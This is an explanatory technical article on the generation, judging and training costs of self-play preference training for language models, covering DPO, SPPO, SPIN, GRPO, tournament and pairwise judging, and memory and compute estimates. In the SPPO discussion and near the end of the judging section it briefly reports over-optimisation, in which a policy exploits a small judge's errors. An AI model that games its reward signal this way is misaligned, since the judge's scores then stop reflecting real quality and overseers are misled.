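# The cost of generating and training on many sampled responses in self-play preference training

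## What happens in one round of self-play preference training?

Self-play preference training fine-tunes a large language model on answers that the model itself has generated. It is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text from a huge corpus. Many requests, such as writing a condolence letter or planning a holiday, have no single correct answer, but a person or another model can usually pick the better of two attempts. Preference training uses these choices to adjust the model's weights so that responses like the better attempt become more probable and responses like the worse one become less probable.

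Early versions of preference training relied on a fixed set of comparisons from human raters. In self-play, the model produces the responses, a second model usually compares them, and the improved model produces the next batch. The name comes from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which got better by playing against copies of themselves.

### The loop

Researchers call the model under training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over possible responses, and generating an answer means drawing a sample from that distribution. Sampling again from the same prompt usually gives a different answer. One self-play round uses this randomness in four steps:

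1. **Generate.** The policy produces N responses to each prompt. These are *candidates*: nobody has yet decided whether to train on them. Reinforcement learning papers call them rollouts.
2. **Judge.** Either a *reward model* gives each candidate a numerical score, or a *pairwise preference model* takes two candidates and estimates the probability that the first is better.
3. **Select.** Some rule picks m of the N candidates. Keeping the best and the worst gives m = 2, keeping one good response and k bad ones gives m = k + 1, and keeping everything gives m = N.
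4. **Update.** The training program computes a loss on the m selected responses and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

The updated policy then generates the candidates for the next round. N and m are chosen separately. Every candidate takes compute to generate and judge, but only the selected ones add to the compute used for training.

### Why train on the model's own answers?

Answers sampled from the current policy are called *on-policy*. Large public collections of comparisons already exist, mostly between answers from other models, so generating new comparisons every round needs a justification.

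The usual reason for comparing a policy's own answers is that training can then correct faults the policy actually has. Suppose a policy habitually pads its answers with disclaimers. If the worse answer in a comparison has that padding, training makes the padding less likely. If both answers come from some other model, training may instead lower the probability of a fault the policy never had, in wording it would almost never produce. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces this view to Tülu 3, an open post-training project from November 2024 that mixed completions from the model under training into a larger pool from other models.

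For two later models, SmolLM 3 and Olmo 3, both from 2025, the developers took the preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, rather than from the model being trained. This pairing is based on an idea called Delta Learning, that the difference between the two answers matters more than where they came from.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a 7-billion-parameter model to solve maths problems, provides a more direct comparison. It tests two versions of rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on answers with the correct result. One version drew all its answers from the initial model, and the other drew them from the current policy. The two performed about equally early on, as expected while the current policy was still close to the initial model, but the version with fresh samples later did clearly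 better. The advantage looks smaller for preference training. Lambert cites several studies in which reinforcement learning outperformed training on preference pairs, but only by a little. So on open-ended prompts, on-policy sampling is better described as helpful than as necessary.

### The loss for one pair

The most common loss in this field comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. For one prompt and one pair of responses, the DPO loss is

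$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \Delta_l), \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)
$$

In this loss, x is the prompt, y_w is the preferred response (the winner), and y_l is the other (the loser). The subscript i stands for either w or l. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the policy, with weights θ, assigns to response y, and π_ref is the same quantity for the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The positive number β controls how strongly the loss keeps the policy close to the reference model. The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training averages this loss over all pairs.

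Each Δ measures how much a response's log-probability has changed since training began. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so Δ_w and Δ_l are both zero and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.69. If β = 0.1 and training raises the winner's log-probability by 5 and lowers the loser's by 5, the expression in the brackets becomes 1 and the loss falls to about 0.31. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.27, so training concentrates on pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

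The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses, so it can fall even when both become less probable, as long as the losing response drops more. Lambert notes that this often happens in practice.

In the original DPO, Rafailov and colleagues sample pairs of responses from the reference model, have people label them, and train on the resulting dataset without sampling again, so the method is not self-play. Repeating the procedure with new samples from each new policy gives *iterative DPO*, the baseline for much of the self-play literature.

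### A loss for a whole group

A pair uses two candidates and ignores the rest. A *group loss* contrasts several good and several bad responses to one prompt in a single term. One version appears in the work of Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2025), in *AMPO* (Active Multi-Preference Optimization), who call it computationally infeasible to train on every candidate and so select a subset first:

$$
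\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{i \in S^+} e^{s_i}}{\sum_{i \in S^+ \cup\, S^-} e^{s_i}}, \qquad s_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) + \alpha\,(r_i - \bar r)
$$

S⁺ contains the selected responses with above-average reward and S⁻ those with below-average reward, for m responses in total. The reward r_i of response y_i lies between 0 and 1, r̄ is the mean reward of the selected responses, and α sets how much the reward shifts the score s_i. The fraction is the share of the group's total weight on responses in S⁺, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one.

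With one good and one bad response, the formula reduces to −log σ(s_good − s_bad). This has the same form as the DPO loss with β = 1, except that it has no reference model and adds a shift for the difference in reward. With more responses, all of them share one denominator, so the gradient for each response depends on the scores of all the others.

### GRPO, a neighbouring method

Much of the measured evidence on large groups of candidates comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The policy samples a group of answers to one question, each answer receives a reward r_i, and the method computes an *advantage*, A_i = (r_i − mean)/(standard deviation), with both statistics taken over the group. If one answer in four is right and rewards are 1 or 0, the right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The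 update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in answers with a negative one, and a clipping rule removes the incentive to move any token's probability too far at once. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a reward model, while more recent maths work such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) uses a rule-based checker. Unlike DPO, GRPO needs a numerical reward for each answer and forms no pairs. By default, it includes the whole group in the loss, so m = N. The *DeepSeekMath* run sampled 64 answers per question and made a single update after each sampling stage.

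### A real example: SPPO

*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, SPPO, that follows the four-step loop closely. The main run started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, and a second run started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team used the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback, a public collection. To avoid overfitting, they split the prompts into three parts of about 20,000 and used one part in each of three rounds.

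In every round the policy generated K = 5 candidates per prompt (K is N in the notation above). PairRM, a pairwise preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, then compared the candidates with one another. The team wanted a pairwise model because human preferences can run in circles, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and no single score per response can represent that. Averaging a candidate's chances against all five, itself included, gives its estimated win rate P̂ against the current policy. The loss for one response is

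$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \eta\left(\hat P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right)^2
$$

where π_t is the policy at the start of round t, which doubles as the reference model, and η is a scaling constant that the experiments set to 1,000. A response that wins exactly half the time has a target of zero, meaning no change in its probability. Above one half the target is positive, and below one half it is negative.

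Since each response has its own target, this loss needs no pairs and works for any number of responses. Wu and colleagues describe putting all K responses into the training set as one straightforward option, but in their experiments they kept only those with the highest and lowest average PairRM scores. They say they did this for a fair comparison with earlier iterative DPO work, which trained on two responses per prompt, and do not cite cost as a reason.

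The three discarded candidates still had some influence, because the win rates of the two survivors were averages over all five. When the team removed that influence by estimating win rates from the two survivors alone, the final score on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark fell only slightly, from 28.53% to 28.26%. Neither version trained on the middle three, so the experiment doesn't show what effect that would have had.

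AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often GPT-4-Turbo, acting as judge, prefers a model's answer to GPT-4-Turbo's own. The scores here are corrected for the judge's bias toward long answers. The Mistral model went from 17.1% before training to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% after successive rounds, and the Llama model went from 22.9% to 38.8% overall. Both models gained most in the first round. In *RSPO*, Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) later extended the Mistral run to nine rounds and found that the third was the best. They suspect over-optimisation, in which the policy increasingly exploits the errors of a small and imperfect judge.

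SPPO is also only partly on-policy. Wu and colleagues call it "semi-online" because the policy generates all the answers for a round before the round's first update. If each batch holds 64 prompts, one pass over 20,000 prompts takes about 310 updates. By the end, the policy is learning from answers generated by a version about 300 updates older. The number of updates since a response was sampled is its *staleness*.

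### SPIN: self-play with nothing to select

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces Self-Play Fine-Tuning (SPIN), which shares the self-play name but skips two of the four steps. SPIN starts from a dataset of prompts with human-written answers. The policy generates one answer to each prompt, and training treats the human answer as the winner and the generated one as the loser. SPIN therefore uses no reward model and, with N = 1, no selection.

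The loss has the same form as DPO. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the reference model stays frozen for a round and then receives the weights of the newly trained policy. The "opponent" is therefore always the previous version of the model.

With 50,000 prompts, SPIN raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on six standard benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. The "human" answers in this experiment came from UltraChat, a corpus of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models. More passes over the first round's data never matched the results of a second round. This is consistent with the argument for fresh samples, but the second round also had twice as much data, because Chen and colleagues added the new answers to the old ones.

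SPIN can improve the policy only until its answers match the distribution of the human answers in the dataset. SPPO doesn't have this limit, but it depends on the quality of its judge and needs a rule for handling the middle-ranked candidates.

### A running example

To quantify that decision, this example uses a model similar in architecture to Llama 3 8B, with about 8 billion parameters, and 60,000 prompts, each used once. The policy generates N = 32 candidates per prompt, and every response is 500 tokens long, a token being a word or part of a word. The prompt count matches SPPO's, and 32 candidates is between the 5 used in SPPO and the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath*. The response length is close to that of the SPPO models' answers on AlpacaEval, which averaged around 2,000 characters, or roughly 500 tokens of English. Leaving out the prompt tokens makes the totals slightly too low, and using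 a uniform length ignores the considerable variation in real answers.

Generation then produces 1.92 million candidates, or 960 million tokens, whatever happens afterwards. How much of that reaches the loss depends on m:

| Responses kept per prompt | Responses in the loss | Tokens in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 (best and worst) | 120,000 | 60 million |
| m = 8 (one good, seven bad) | 480,000 | 240 million |
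| m = 32 (all candidates) | 1.92 million | 960 million |

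## What does it cost to generate and judge many candidates?

In the running example, the policy has to generate all 960 million tokens before any selection rule can choose among the responses. Generation time depends mostly on how many responses the hardware processes at once, and only loosely on the amount of arithmetic. The computation needed for judging varies even more, depending on the judge. Scoring 32 candidates takes anywhere from a twentieth of the arithmetic of generating them to more than 300 times as much.

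### Decoding and memory bandwidth

A language model generates text one token at a time, a process called *decoding*. At each step, it runs all its layers once to get a probability distribution over the next token, draws a token from that distribution, and adds it to the text. A 500-token response takes 500 steps, which can't run in parallel because each depends on the token from the step before. The prompt's tokens are all available from the start, so the model can process them together in a single pass, called *prefill*.

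Every decoding step uses every weight in the model. The 8 billion parameters of the running example occupy 16 GB at two bytes each, and all 16 GB must move from the accelerator's memory to its arithmetic units at each step. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, moves about 3.35 TB per second, so the transfer takes at least 4.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about 16 billion operations, which the same chip can finish in under 0.02 milliseconds. When the model generates a single response, decoding is therefore *memory-bandwidth-bound*, meaning that memory transfer limits its speed, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

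Batching avoids this problem. Once a block of weights has reached the arithmetic units, the chip can apply it to many responses before fetching the next block. A batch can include all 32 candidates for one prompt, along with candidates for other prompts.

*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with Llama 3.1 8B on A40s, which are slower GPUs. With each copy of the model split over two GPUs, a decoding step took 15.37 milliseconds for a single response and 24.41 milliseconds for a batch of 128. The step took 59% longer but produced 128 times as many tokens. Some of that gain comes from using GPUs that would otherwise be idle, since an eight-GPU machine holds four copies of the model and a single response uses only one. But even one copy, handling 32 of the 128 responses, produces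 about twenty times as many tokens per second as it does with a single response.

### The key-value cache

A batch can grow only until memory fills up, mostly with the *key-value cache*. Attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, computes a key vector and a value vector for every token in every layer. It compares each new token with the keys of all earlier tokens to determine how much of each value goes into the result. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the response grows, so the inference engine (the program that runs the model) stores them in this cache instead of recomputing them at every step.

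A model with the architecture of Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each a vector of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the cache for one token takes

$$
2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes} = 128 \text{ KiB}.
$$

A 500-token response therefore needs about 66 MB, and 32 candidates need 2.1 GB.

All 32 candidates follow the same prompt, so the engine can run prefill once and keep one copy of the prompt's keys and values for the whole group. This saves about 0.8 GB for a 200-token prompt. For a 4,000-token document, it reduces prompt storage from 16.8 GB to 0.5 GB, which can determine whether the group fits on the GPU. The candidates' own tokens need separate storage because the responses diverge after the first few words.

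An H100 has 80 GB of memory. After the weights and some working space, there is room for about 900 full-length responses, for example 32 candidates for each of 28 prompts.

Some recent models need far less cache. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a model whose main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about 1/147 of the figure above. Several layers share one set of keys and values, which the model stores in compressed form with four bits per number. At that rate, 32 candidates of 500 tokens would need 14 MB, plus a small separate cache for the most recent tokens, so the cache is much less likely to limit how many short candidates can run together. The weights still need a lot of memory because the model's backbone has 552 billion parameters, although it uses only 16 billion of them for each token it decodes.

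### The running example in operations and in hours

The usual estimate for one token is two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For one prompt in the running example, that gives

$$
2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 500 \times 32 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations},
$$

and for 60,000 prompts about 1.5 × 10¹⁹. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones, but at 500 tokens this adds less than 1%.

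At its peak rate of about 990 trillion operations per second, one H100 would perform 1.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in 4.3 hours. How close generation can get to that rate depends on the batch size. In the table below, each step reads the weights once and each response's cache, which is half full on average and adds about 33 MB per response.

| Responses decoded together | Data read per step | Fastest possible step | Time for 960 million tokens on one H100 |
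|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 GB | 4.8 ms | 53 days |
| 32 | 17.0 GB | 5.1 ms | 42 hours |
| 256 | 24.4 GB | 7.3 ms | 7.6 hours |
| 896 | 45.4 GB | 14.5 ms | 4.3 hours |

The operation count is the same in every row, but the time falls by a factor of about 300. Memory bandwidth is the limit in the first three rows. In the last row, arithmetic has just become the limit, so a larger batch would not reduce the time further even if it fitted in memory. The gains from larger batches shrink before that point because the whole batch shares the weights, but the cache must be read separately for each response.

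All of these times are lower bounds because they assume perfect use of the hardware, and real systems fall well short of that. In the measurements by Zhao and colleagues, each A40 averaged 13.71 trillion operations per second while the batch of 128 was full, less than a tenth of the chip's peak of roughly 150 trillion. Generation times estimated from operation counts are therefore unreliable and nearly always too low.

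### The long tail

So far we have assumed that every response has the same length. In real batches, some responses run much longer than the rest. As the short ones finish, the batch shrinks and generation slows towards the speed in the first row of the table.

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in terms of *work* and *depth*. Work is the total number of operations. Depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must run one after another, which extra hardware can't shorten. Additional candidates increase the work but not the depth, so with enough GPUs, 32 candidates can take little longer than one. A longer response increases both, and the longest response in a batch determines the depth of the whole batch.

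Zhao and colleagues measured generation time in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where answers contain long chains of reasoning. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on eight A40 GPUs with 128 responses per training step. Generation took between 64% and 82% of each step's time, and its share grew as they raised the maximum response length. For between 46% and 82% of the generation time, only one response was still being generated. About 2% of responses went past 16,000 tokens, or nearly three per batch. Near the end of generation, each GPU's speed had dropped from 13.71 trillion operations per second to 0.11 trillion.

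Answers to open-ended prompts are usually shorter than worked solutions to hard maths problems, so these percentages don't carry over directly. But a few long responses can still add a lot of generation time, even at modest lengths. Suppose that in each batch of 896 responses from the running example, one reaches 4,000 tokens and the others stop at 500. On an H100, the first 500 steps take about 7 seconds. The last response then needs another 3,500 steps, which take 17 seconds with the GPU almost idle. If every batch had to finish before the next could start, this would add about 10 hours over the 2,143 batches, more than twice the 4.3 hours that generation would otherwise need.

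Whether batches have to wait depends on the training schedule. In the reinforcement learning runs above, the policy is updated after each batch, so the next batch can't begin until the last response is finished. With SPPO's round-based schedule, the engine can start a new response as soon as an old one finishes, so the batch stays full until the round is nearly over. With three rounds, the 17-second tail would occur three times instead of 2,143. The drawback is that SPPO trains on responses from an older version of the policy, as do asynchronous systems that train and generate at the same time.

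When training does have to wait for the last responses, Zhao and colleagues speed those up by changing how many GPUs share one copy of the model during generation. Splitting each layer over more GPUs lets each GPU read fewer weights per step, but the GPUs have to exchange more data. Going from two GPUs to eight cut the step time for a single response from 15.37 to 9.64 milliseconds, but with 128 responses it raised the step time from 24.41 to 30.87 milliseconds. The system therefore starts with fewer GPUs per copy and switches to more when few responses remain, provided the predicted time saved exceeds the time needed to rearrange the weights and caches. This shortened generation by up to 34.6% and the whole training step by up to 27.2%.

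### Judging with a reward model

A reward model scores each candidate in one pass, so it needs N passes per prompt. Lambert describes the standard design, in which a final layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. Because the model doesn't have to decode anything, it processes all the tokens of a response together, as in prefill, and transfers its weights once for hundreds or thousands of tokens.

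An 8-billion-parameter reward model performs about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations to judge the 32 candidates for a prompt, the same number the policy needed to generate them. Judging should still finish much sooner, because it uses the hardware far more efficiently and doesn't end in a series of single-token steps. Besta and colleagues likewise rate reward models as considerably less demanding to run than generation, except for process reward models, which score the intermediate steps of an argument and may need many passes for each response.

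### Why comparing every pair gets expensive

A pairwise preference model usually takes the prompt and two responses as one input, so it needs a separate pass for each pair. Comparing every candidate with every other takes

$$
\frac{N(N-1)}{2}
$$

passes. That is 10 for the five candidates in SPPO, 496 for N = 32 and 2,016 for N = 64. Over the 60,000 prompts of the running example it comes to 29.8 million comparisons, against 1.92 million passes for a reward model. Each comparison also covers two responses, so it processes twice as many tokens.

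Papers often treat the compute needed for judging with a small model as negligible, which is reasonable at N = 5 but not at N = 32. PairRM, the 0.4-billion-parameter model used in SPPO, needs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations to compare two 500-token responses. Comparing all ten pairs of five candidates takes about a fifth as many operations as generating the candidates with an 8-billion-parameter policy. But generation grows in proportion to N, while the number of pairs grows roughly with its square, so judging and generation require equal numbers of operations at N = 21. At N = 32, comparing all pairs takes 1.6 times as many operations as generation.

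The exact SPPO update contains a normalising constant for each prompt. Estimating it from B extra samples would take on the order of N × B more comparisons. Wu and colleagues avoided these comparisons by replacing the constant with a fixed value, which is the source of the ½ in the SPPO loss.

### Fewer opponents per candidate

If the aim is an average win rate, each candidate can be compared with a random sample of the others. With four opponents each, 32 candidates need only 64 comparisons, but the estimates are noisy. When every comparison ends in a clear win or loss, the standard error of a win rate based on k opponents can be as high as 0.5/√k, or 0.25 for four opponents. Four opponents are enough to separate very good candidates from very bad ones, but not to rank the middle of the group.

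In one experiment, SPPO estimated win rates from only two responses, but these were the best and worst of five, and finding them had already required comparisons among all five. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a single opponent is enough.

A knockout tournament avoids comparing every pair of responses. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five tournament formats while training an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks such as planning a trip, with N = 8 responses per prompt. In the best of the formats that don't compare every pair, the policy first produces one response by always choosing the most probable token. The judge compares the other seven with this response to get a provisional ranking. The knockout then pairs the top-ranked response with the bottom-ranked one, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, so that strong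 responses don't eliminate each other early. This takes 2N − 2 comparisons in total, N − 1 for the ranking and N − 1 for the knockout.

With 14 comparisons per prompt, this format produced a model that beat reference answers 32.5% of the time on a travel-planning benchmark. Comparing all 28 pairs gave 32.9%, and the model before reinforcement learning scored 16.4%. A format that used the same number of comparisons but random starting positions, and eliminated a response after two defeats, reached 30.2%. The benchmark has only 250 test queries, so a gap of two or three points could be chance. Still, the result supports the claim that half the comparisons were enough at N = 8. At N = 32, the format would need 62 comparisons instead of 496, but the experiment doesn't show whether the ranking would be as reliable there.

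In best-versus-worst selection, a knockout tournament identifies the worst response with less certainty than the best. The winner has beaten several opponents, but half the responses lose in the first round, and their order depends on average scores from very few comparisons.

Many pairwise schemes also judge each pair twice. Language-model judges often favour the first or second response because of its position, so *ArenaRL* presents each pair in both orders and adds the scores. Comparing all pairs of 32 candidates this way takes 992 calls to the judge, and the seeded knockout takes 124.

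### What the comparisons cost in hours

The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed several judging schemes while training a 7-billion-parameter model to write long research answers. They generated eight candidates per prompt and used a 72-billion-parameter language model as the judge. The table gives each scheme's training time and the resulting model's score on a research-report benchmark after one pass through the data.

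| Judging scheme | Judge calls per prompt | Training time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response alone | 8 | 11.5 hours | 38.98 |
| One knockout | 7 | 59.7 hours | 42.40 |
| Two knockouts | 14 | 62.9 hours | 51.01 |
| Three knockouts | 21 | 67.8 hours | 52.28 |
| Four knockouts | 28 | 73.1 hours | 46.33 |
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 hours | 46.25 |

One knockout used fewer calls than scoring each response alone, but the run took five times as long. Going from one knockout to four added 21 calls per prompt but only 13 hours. At that rate, the seven calls per prompt in the first knockout would take about 4.5 hours, leaving about 55 hours that depend little on the number of calls.

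Some of the gap could come from longer inputs, since each comparison contains two research reports, and from the knockout format, in which each round has to wait for the previous one. Waiting can't explain all of it, because comparing all pairs involves no rounds and was even slower. The times also include generation and training, so a reward scheme would take longer if it led the policy to write longer reports or run more web searches. The experiment can't separate these causes.

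No number of comparisons scored clearly best. Three knockouts gave the best result after one pass through the data, but after a second pass that model's score had fallen to 47.81, below the 50.57 from comparing all pairs. The score with four knockouts had risen to 55.04. Each figure comes from a single training run. Relative judging did better than most of the single-response schemes in this setting.

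### Comparing all pairs with only N passes

Another approach keeps the full set of comparisons but uses almost no compute for each one. A pairwise model uses most of its compute running a neural network over two responses together. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead runs the network once per response to produce a short vector, then compares any two vectors with a simple formula.

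A reward model already does something similar with a single number. The standard formula, the *Bradley-Terry model*, takes the probability that one response beats another to be σ(r_i − r_j), where r is the reward. But single numbers can't capture the circular preferences that led SPPO's team to choose a pairwise model. The vector method, called GPM, gives each response k pairs of numbers (a, b) and computes

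$$
s_{ij} = \sum_{l=1}^{k} \lambda_l \left(a_{i,l}\, b_{j,l} - b_{i,l}\, a_{j,l}\right), \qquad P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j) = \sigma(s_{ij}).
$$

The weights λ depend on the prompt, so different qualities can matter for different requests. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of s, so the order of presentation can't affect the result.

If each response is described by a single pair of numbers, it is a point on a plane, and the formula measures the angle from one response to another. Three points spaced evenly around a circle behave like rock, paper and scissors, with each beating the next by the same margin. If b is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a_i − a_j, the difference between two rewards.

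For 32 candidates, GPM needs 32 passes through the network. It then compares the 496 pairs of candidates using a few dozen operations each, which is negligible beside the trillions in a single pass. A method such as SPPO could therefore use win rates against all 32 candidates with about as much compute as a reward model needs.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On data built to contain circular preferences, GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly. On RewardBench, a general test of whether a judge picks the better of two answers, GPM raised the average score of a 2-billion-parameter judge from 74.85 to 82.29. The gain for an 8-billion-parameter judge was small, from 90.56 to 91.90.

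The authors also trained policies with both kinds of judge, using SPPO and a variant of their own. GPM gave higher raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, but its policies also wrote longer answers. After three rounds, the policies trained with ordinary reward models had the higher length-corrected win rate in all four comparisons. With SPPO and 8-billion-parameter judges, for example, they scored 42.55% against 39.45% for GPM. So GPM avoids computation that grows quadratically with the number of responses, but these results don't show that its richer preferences lead to a better policy. Because the comparison is with ordinary reward models, it also doesn't show how much accuracy GPM loses by never processing two responses side by side.

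### Small scorers and large judges

The size of the judge and whether it generates text matter more than the number of comparisons. In a common setup that Lambert describes, a general-purpose language model receives instructions, the prompt and two responses, then generates a short explanation before its verdict. It has to decode that explanation token by token. If each explanation is 200 tokens long, comparing all pairs in the running example means generating 6 billion tokens of explanation, more than six times the combined length of all the candidates.

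The next table compares the main options on one scale. It assumes 500-token responses and a 200-token explanation from the 72-billion-parameter judge on each call, and it counts each pair in one order only.

| Judge | Calls per prompt | Operations per prompt | Relative to generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4B reward model | 32 | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.05 |
| 0.4B pairwise model, seeded knockout | 62 | 5.0 × 10¹³ | 0.2 |
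| 8B reward model or GPM | 32 | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 0.4B pairwise model, all pairs | 496 | 4.0 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 |
| 72B judge, each response alone | 32 | 3.2 × 10¹⁵ | 13 |
| 72B judge, seeded knockout | 62 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 42 |
| 72B judge, all pairs | 496 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ | 335 |

When the judge is large, judging takes more compute than generation. The operations needed to compare 32 candidates in all pairs with a 72-billion-parameter model would be enough to generate thousands more candidates and score them with a small reward model.

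Spending more on judging doesn't reliably improve the judgments. According to Lambert, language models used as judges tend to score below dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Wu and colleagues chose PairRM partly because it performed about as well as some much larger reward models, including one with 13 billion parameters.

A scheme that uses more compute may still be worth it in some cases. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang and colleagues found that when a language model scored responses one at a time, repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. GRPO with these scores left the travel-planning result at its starting 16.4%, while tournament rankings raised it to 41.8% in the main experiment. However, the tournament judge also saw the reasoning and searches behind each answer, while the single scores covered only the final answer, so the gain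 may not come entirely from comparing responses.

Tang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation in SPPO's later rounds, and point out that a preference model may be accurate only on responses similar to the original policy's. Each self-play round moves the policy further from the original, and generating more candidates makes it more likely that one will score well because of a judging error. A cheap judge that works in the first round may therefore need checking against a stronger one in later rounds. Checking a sample of prompts would be enough to detect a problem, and would cost a small fraction of what it would to use the stronger judge throughout.

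## What does each response cost once it enters the loss?

Generating a candidate and scoring it with a reward model require only forward passes. Training on the candidate also requires a backward pass, which computes how each of the policy's 8 billion weights affects the loss. Per token, training takes about three times as many operations as generation. It also needs far more memory, because the program has to keep results from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them.

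### A training step

A step starts with a *forward pass*, in which the policy receives the prompt and a finished response and computes the probability of each response token given the tokens before it. The model processes all positions in parallel, as in prefill. The log-probabilities sum to log π_θ(y | x), which enters the DPO loss and the group loss.

The *backward pass* then computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. It starts from the loss and goes through the layers in reverse order. Most of a layer's work consists of multiplying an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to produce an output Wx. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the backward pass computes two products:

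$$
\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W} = g\,x^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x} = W^{\top} g.
$$

The first product is the gradient for the layer's own weights, and the second becomes the g of the layer before it. Since the first product contains x, the program needs every layer's input again, long after the forward pass computed it. Researchers call these intermediate results *activations*.

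Finally, the *optimizer* changes the weights. Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and uses them to set the size of each change.

The optimizer runs once per batch, so it does the same amount of work however many responses the batch contains. The amount of data sent between GPUs doesn't depend on the number of responses either. When eight GPUs each process part of a batch, they have to add up their gradients before the update. According to *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026), each of n GPUs sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradients when using the usual ring method. In the running example, the gradients take up 16 GB, so each of the eight GPUs sends 28 GB per update.

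### Memory for the model itself

Training needs several numbers for each parameter, some in 16-bit and some in 32-bit precision. The usual count comes from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on splitting this memory between GPUs:

| What the memory holds | Bytes per parameter | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 GB |
| Second copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 GB |
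| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 64 GB |
| Total | 16 | 128 GB |

Training keeps a second copy of the weights because a single update is often too small to register in 16 bits. The recipe in *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total to 18 bytes per parameter, or 144 GB for this model.

Either total exceeds the 80 GB of memory on an H100, so one such GPU can't fully train an 8-billion-parameter model with this recipe, even before it processes any responses. Developers therefore divide the numbers among several GPUs. With eight, each GPU holds 16 GB. This memory use is the same for m = 2 and m = 32.

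### Memory for the responses

The memory that does grow with m consists mainly of activations and output scores.

*Scalable Parameter and Memory Efficient Pretraining for LLM* (2025) lists what a model of the Llama type stores in each layer. For every token, the attention part keeps about five vectors of the model's basic width, and the feed-forward part keeps four vectors of a larger width. In Llama 3 8B, these widths are 4,096 and 14,336. With 32 layers and two bytes per number, this gives

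$$
32 \times (5 \times 4{,}096 + 4 \times 14{,}336) \times 2 \approx 5.0 \text{ million bytes per token},
$$

or 2.5 GB for a 500-token response. The estimate leaves out the table of attention weights between all pairs of tokens, which current attention code avoids storing. Even so, it is 38 times the size of the key-value cache that the same token needs during generation.

Generation and judging don't need this extra memory because they have no backward pass. Besta and colleagues point out that a model that only runs forward can reuse the same working memory for each layer, while training has to keep every layer's results.

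Most large training runs store only the input of each layer and recompute the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. This technique, *activation checkpointing*, reduces the stored amount to 256 KiB per token in the running example, plus working memory for the layer being recomputed. It requires roughly one extra forward pass.

The output scores are a separate problem. At every position, the policy's last layer produces one score for each entry in its vocabulary, and the program converts these scores into probabilities. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 entries, so one 32-bit copy of the scores for 32 responses takes

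$$
32 \times 500 \times 128{,}256 \times 4 \approx 8.2 \text{ GB}.
$$

Bekman and colleagues get the same figure for a single sequence of 16,000 tokens, and note that the loss computation uses two copies. The two copies take up 16.4 GB, although the loss uses only one probability per position, that of the token that occurs there.

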